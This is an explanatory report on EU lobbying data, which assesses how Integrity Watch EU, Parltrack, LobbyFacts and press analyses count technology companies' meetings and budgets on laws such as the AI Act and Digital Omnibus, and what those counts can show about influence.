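The meetings also took place in the parliamentary term after the speeches and amendments, so the test could include only re-elected MEPs. The team collected the data before all MEPs had to publish their meetings, so some pairs with no recorded meeting had surely met. Suresh and colleagues give no error rate for the name matching. Missing meetings and matching errors would usually make the two groups of pairs look more alike, so the true association may be somewhat stronger than the test suggests, but it would still not be evidence of influence. The researchers treat a high score as a sign of similar views that needs further investigation, and they name no individual pairs.

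Utrecht University's *Lobbying in Europe* offers a dataset of MEP meetings from 2019 onwards, which its team scraped directly from Parliament's website and deposited in a public research archive. The dataset's licence prohibits commercial use, whereas Integrity Watch EU's allows it. Comparing the two datasets could reveal copying errors, or entries that MEPs later edited or deleted, but not meetings that MEPs never declared, because both datasets rely on the same declarations.

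## Tracking technology companies on EU digital laws

TI EU has used its meeting data to study technology companies since June 2015, when the data showed that Google had held 29 meetings, more than any other company. The Register's *Google meets more EU apparatchiks than anyone else in Brussels* listed some of the subjects, including copyright, data protection, the Commission's antitrust investigation into Google's search engine, terrorist propaganda online and internet sales by Irish food companies.

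Kergueno (2017) found in *The Über-Lobbyists* that the declared lobby budgets of 24 Silicon Valley companies had risen by 278% since 2014. Much of that rise came from companies that had only recently joined the register. Only ten of the 24 have a figure for 2014 in Kergueno's table, and their combined budgets rose from about €3.6 million to €9.2 million, or by roughly 160%.

The following year TI EU examined the Commission's two digital portfolios. Kergueno (2018), in *It's always sunny in Silicon Valley*, counted 4,342 meetings in them between November 2014 and November 2018, 18% of the meetings the Commission had published. About 82% were with companies or industry associations, while civil society's share rose from 7% to 10%. In most policy areas officials mainly met European associations, but only four of the 20 organisations with the most digital meetings were trade associations. The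 rest were mostly large companies that lobbied for themselves.

### The 2021 report on five companies

*Deep Pockets, Open Doors* (Kergueno, Aiossa and colleagues, 2021) is TI EU's largest study of the sector. It covers Amazon, Apple, Facebook (now Meta), Google and Microsoft. It combines the Transparency Register and the two institutions' meeting records with lobbying data from France, Ireland and the United Kingdom. Organisations usually declare their budgets as a range, and the report uses the lower end.

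Its methods section gives 1 February 2020 as the end date of the meeting data. This is almost certainly a misprint for 2021, because the report discusses meetings about Covid-19 throughout 2020 and counts 12,794 Parliament meetings, while TI EU had found only 8,310 by June 2020.

| Company | Commission meetings under Juncker | Published meetings with MEPs since July 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 212 | 50 |
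| Microsoft | 112 | 28 |
| Facebook | 109 | 40 |
| Amazon | 60 | 17 |
| Apple | 46 | 18 |

The 153 meetings with MEPs are just over 1% of the Parliament total. Only 48% of MEPs had published any meetings, so Kergueno and colleagues drew no conclusion about how intensely the companies had lobbied Parliament.

The five companies also lobby through other organisations. They belonged to 66 associations, think tanks and similar bodies, which had 1,152 meetings with the Commission under Juncker, 40% of them on the digital single market. According to the report, these bodies do not necessarily share the companies' positions. The five also paid 26 consultancies and law firms between €3 million and nearly €8 million a year. The companies' in-house totals do not automatically include this money, according to *Transparency International EU report on big tech lobbying in Brussels* (Pearson, 2021).

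Some lobbying on EU laws took place in national capitals, for which Integrity Watch EU has no data. In Ireland, 36% of the five companies' 235 lobbying returns concerned EU laws and policies. In France, about a quarter of their 99 declared activities did.

The report also found that the corporate share of digital meetings fell from 84% under Juncker to 75% under von der Leyen. The choice of portfolios may explain much of this fall. For von der Leyen's Commission, TI EU included the Values and Transparency portfolio, where only 44% of meetings were with corporate lobbyists. If that share applies to all 209 meetings in the portfolio, the corporate share in the other two digital portfolios was about 81%.

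### Google's budget and the number of digital meetings

According to the 2021 report, Google's declared budget had grown by 360% since December 2014, to €5.75 million. That percentage must be based on €1.25 million, the 2014 figure in Kergueno's 2017 table. But The Register reported that Google was declaring around €3.5 million by June 2015, and the rise is only about 64% from that figure.

Half of the increase in euros therefore appeared within about six months. Google's lobbying may have expanded that quickly. Fortune (2016) linked its higher spending to Margrethe Vestager becoming competition Commissioner in 2014 and the more confrontational approach that followed. But a new declaration can also cover a different financial year or include costs that the old one left out. According to a note under the 2017 table, its figures can come from earlier financial years. The 360% figure correctly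 describes the change in what Google declared, but it is weak evidence of how much Google's lobbying grew.

The second puzzling figure is the report's count of 3,363 digital meetings in Juncker's full term, almost 1,000 fewer than the 4,342 TI EU had counted a year before the term ended. The report doesn't explain the difference. It lists the portfolios it treated as digital for von der Leyen's term but not for Juncker's, so it may have used a narrower definition than the 2018 analysis.

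TI EU may also have changed how it counted meetings in general. If 4,342 meetings were 18% of the total in 2018, the database then held about 24,000 meetings from four years. The 2021 report has 30,016 meetings, roughly 6,000 of them under von der Leyen, which again leaves about 24,000 for Juncker, but over five years. This could be because TI EU had stopped counting a meeting once for every organisation present. Recounting meetings from the original records would be a more reliable way to tell whether digital lobbying grew than comparing these two studies.

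### Press analyses in 2025 and 2026

Euronews' *Who has the Commission had meetings with* (2025) used TI EU's figures on meetings in the first months of the current Commission. Digital issues were mentioned in 492 of the 5,813 meetings. These issues included the AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to their risks, and enforcement of the Digital Services Act, which sets rules for online platforms.

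That is about 8% of the total, compared with nearly 20% in TI EU's earlier studies, but the meetings were counted differently, so the lower share does not mean that interest in digital laws collapsed. The earlier studies counted all meetings in the digital portfolios, whereas the 492 are only those whose published subject mentions a digital issue. The 2025 data also include managers from every department, most of whom do not work on digital policy.

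*Big Tech satsar miljoner på att påverka EU* (Andersen, 2026), an article on the Swedish business site Realtid, summarises an October 2026 Financial Times analysis of lobbying since the June 2024 elections. Google and its subsidiaries had 302 meetings with the Commission and Parliament, Apple had 257 and Amazon 239, each more than any European company. Twenty-two of Google's meetings concerned the Digital Omnibus, the Commission's November 2025 proposal to loosen EU rules on AI and data protection.

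*Apple among biggest corporate lobbyists in Brussels, per report* (Mendes, 2026) confirms that the newspaper used the official register and the two institutions' own meeting databases. The newspaper found errors and gaps in the records, checked some results by hand and called its totals estimates. It also counted about 29,000 meetings between MEPs and unregistered organisations, but some of these organisations may be registered, since free-text entries are hard to match.

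The Dutch trade publication Emerce did its own count of Commission meetings from 2025 to September 2026. *American tech lobby spends more in Brussels than any individual EU firm* (Kitson, 2026) reports the results and mentions Integrity Watch EU only as another source to consult. Registered American companies averaged 5.5 meetings each, compared with 2.4 for European ones. Without American groups that register a European address, such as Google, Amazon and Meta, American companies had only 1.6 times as many meetings as European ones.

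Emerce lists Apple, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, the chipmaker NVIDIA, the bank JPMorgan Chase, and Anthropic as the American companies with the most meetings. OpenAI and Anthropic rank high even though in 2025 Agence Europe's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation* still described them as recent arrivals in Brussels. Google and Amazon are missing, probably because of their European addresses, although that does not explain why Meta is on the list. The list is therefore not a reliable ranking of all American-owned companies.

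*5 things to know about U.S. lobbying in Brussels* (Dalla Vecchia and Di Sario, 2026), an article for The Parliament magazine, uses data from MEP Analytics, a commercial service. It reports that Google, Apple, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft had 458 meetings with 206 MEPs between Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025 and about the end of May 2026. Meetings with leading US technology firms rose from 37.1 a month at the end of Joe Biden's presidency to 44.5 under Trump, a 20% increase. The real increase may be smaller, because the data for the Biden period start only in July 2024 and so include a summer break and the first weeks of a new Parliament, when fewer meetings would be normal.

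### Declared budgets in 2026

The same companies now declare much larger budgets. Agence Europe's *Tech giants top lobbying spending* gives €10 million for Meta, €9 million for Amazon and €8 million for Apple. TI EU's 2021 report listed only €2 million for Apple.

Google is the exception. Andersen puts its budget at €5.5 million to €6 million, about the same as in 2021. Kitson gives the figure as €4.5 million, which may come from an older declaration, since LobbyControl's *Lobby League 2026* (2026) reports that Google added €1 million in the past year. On either figure, Google declares the least of the five companies but had more meetings than Apple or Amazon.

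### Campaigners' counts on the AI Act and the Digital Omnibus

Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory in Brussels and LobbyControl in Germany, have published the most detailed work on technology lobbying. They took their main meeting counts from the official records without using Integrity Watch EU.

*Byte by byte*, Corporate Europe Observatory's study of the AI Act negotiations, used data from Parltrack, an independent project that copies records from Parliament's website. On 12 October 2023, Parltrack collected records of 51,846 meetings. The researchers counted a meeting as about AI if its title or related-file field mentioned AI in any language, and classified the lobbyists using public information.

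The study found 277 MEP meetings on AI in 2023, of which 185, or two-thirds, were with companies and trade associations, up from 56% in 2019–2022. OpenAI, new to the list of top lobbyists, had seven. Most MEPs did not yet have to publish their meetings, so the true totals were probably higher. The study also counted 97 meetings on AI with senior Commission officials in 2023, 84 of them with industry.

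In October 2025 the two groups published a study of the first half of that year. MLex's *Tech lobby's expenditure in EU hit record high* (2025) reports that the study was based on the Transparency Register. AppleInsider's *Apple spent more than ever lobbying politicians in the EU in 2025* gives a total of 146 Commission meetings for the five large companies, 58 of which mentioned AI. Amazon had 43 meetings, Microsoft 36, Google 35, Apple 29 and Meta 27. These add up to 170, so the 146 probably counts joint meetings once.

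A later study of the Digital Omnibus drew attention to Meta's meetings with far-right MEPs. According to The Brussels Times' *US tech giants allying with European far-right to strip back EU rules*, Meta had met them 38 times in the current term, compared with once in the previous one. However, there are now more far-right MEPs, and few of them published their meetings for most of the previous term, so some earlier meetings with Meta could easily have gone unpublished.

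American lobbying in general does not mainly target the far right either. Dalla Vecchia and Di Sario found that the three groups to the right of the centre-right European People's Party (EPP) hold 27% of the seats but had 11.8% of the meetings with US organisations. Meta's approach may be specific to Meta, or to laws where the EPP might need far-right votes.

### Which tool to use

Integrity Watch EU is the quickest way to see who met a particular Commissioner or department, but it is less suited to following a company's budget over time. TI EU used LobbyFacts for that in its 2017 study. LobbyFacts, run by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, keeps older versions of register entries that organisations have since overwritten.

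Parltrack is better for following one law through Parliament, since it also collects amendments and votes, but its users have to work with raw data and classify the lobbyists themselves. Collecting data directly from the institutions' websites, as the Financial Times did, takes the most work but lets researchers set their own rules for handling subsidiaries, joint meetings and misspelt names.

### Does access bring influence?

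According to Euronews, Kergueno and Schmoland of TI EU argue that unbalanced access can lead to policy capture. Euronews also reports that companies had nearly 37% of the meetings in the first months of the current Commission, while trade and business associations had almost 30% and NGOs had 16%.

The Commission told The Brussels Times that it "firmly rejects" the claim that technology companies had shaped the Digital Omnibus. It said civil society, small businesses and academic institutions had been given an equal opportunity to share their views. CCIA Europe, a technology trade association, denied that its meetings with far-right MEPs had increased. TechCentral.ie reported in October 2025 that technology firms argue lobbying helps lawmakers understand a complex industry.

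Meeting counts cannot show whether companies and NGOs had equal opportunities to meet officials, because they don't record who was refused a meeting or who never asked for one. If companies request four times as many meetings as NGOs and officials accept every request, the counts will look the same as if officials had favoured companies. But campaigners can reasonably reply that large companies can afford to ask more often, and that officials who want balanced advice should seek out underrepresented groups.

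Having many meetings does not guarantee success. In the Financial Times analysis, the environmental group WWF had 431 meetings and Transport & Environment had 410, both more than Google. According to Andersen, environmental groups still struggled to stop several changes to EU climate policy. Transport & Environment said it had become harder to meet MEPs from the EPP, Parliament's largest group, so who agrees to meet a group may matter more than how many meetings it has.

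TI EU has acknowledged much of this problem. In its 2021 press release, Pearson wrote that patchy rules made it "impossible to paint a full picture" of how lobbyists shape laws. Pearson was referring to missing data and did not distinguish access from influence. Even a complete list of meetings would not show which ones changed a law.

An investigator needs to know what each lobbyist asked for. Alexander Fanta, a reporter for the investigative site Follow the Money, started from published Commission meetings with Meta, Amazon and Apple. The Commission had already put the minutes online, so he requested internal reports, transcripts and e-mails.

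Meeting notes can reveal disagreements between technology companies that a count of their meetings would miss by grouping the companies together. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Warns EU Antitrust Watchdogs of Big Tech's Data Dominance* (2025) describes notes from a September 2025 meeting at which OpenAI complained to EU antitrust officials about Google, Microsoft and Apple.

The next step is to compare the requests with successive drafts of the law, as can be done for the AI Act. In March 2023, the two MEPs leading Parliament's work proposed treating systems such as ChatGPT as high-risk. MEPs recorded 67 meetings on AI that month, more than in any other month that year. Minutes obtained by Corporate Europe Observatory show that Microsoft asked the Commission, also in March, to regulate risky applications rather than the technology itself. By June, Parliament had dropped the high-risk label for such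 systems as a whole and proposed lighter duties for foundation models, which developers can adapt to many uses.

The timing and content make it plausible that lobbying contributed. But some conservative MEPs had opposed the March proposal for their own reasons, and the companies disliked the replacement too. Investigators cannot check what the companies told MEPs as they can with the Commission, because freedom of information requests do not cover MEPs' own meetings.

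Position papers allow a closer comparison because they often propose exact wording. During the final negotiations, Meta sent governments a 134-page document that set its preferred text beside the versions of the Commission, Parliament and Council. A researcher could check each of Meta's suggestions against the final law, including those that lawmakers rejected, since counting only the matches would make almost any active lobbyist look influential.

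A match can also have more than one source. The Digital Omnibus would let companies refuse personal data requests that they consider abusive, or charge for them. According to the study that The Brussels Times describes, both Google and the German government had argued for this. To separate their effects, an investigator would have to find out who raised the idea first and what officials wrote about it at the time.

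Some of the most useful evidence comes from sources that Integrity Watch EU does not cover. Duffy (2026), in *Die Kampagne von Big Tech gegen den Datenschutz in Europa*, begins with an e-mail from March 2026 in which a Meta lobbyist asked a Danish official about the Council's work on the Digital Omnibus. At the time, the Council was removing some of the Commission's proposed changes. By late October, under a new Irish presidency, national governments had agreed a position that restored many of them. The e-mail shows that Meta was following the negotiations closely, but not what persuaded the governments to change course.
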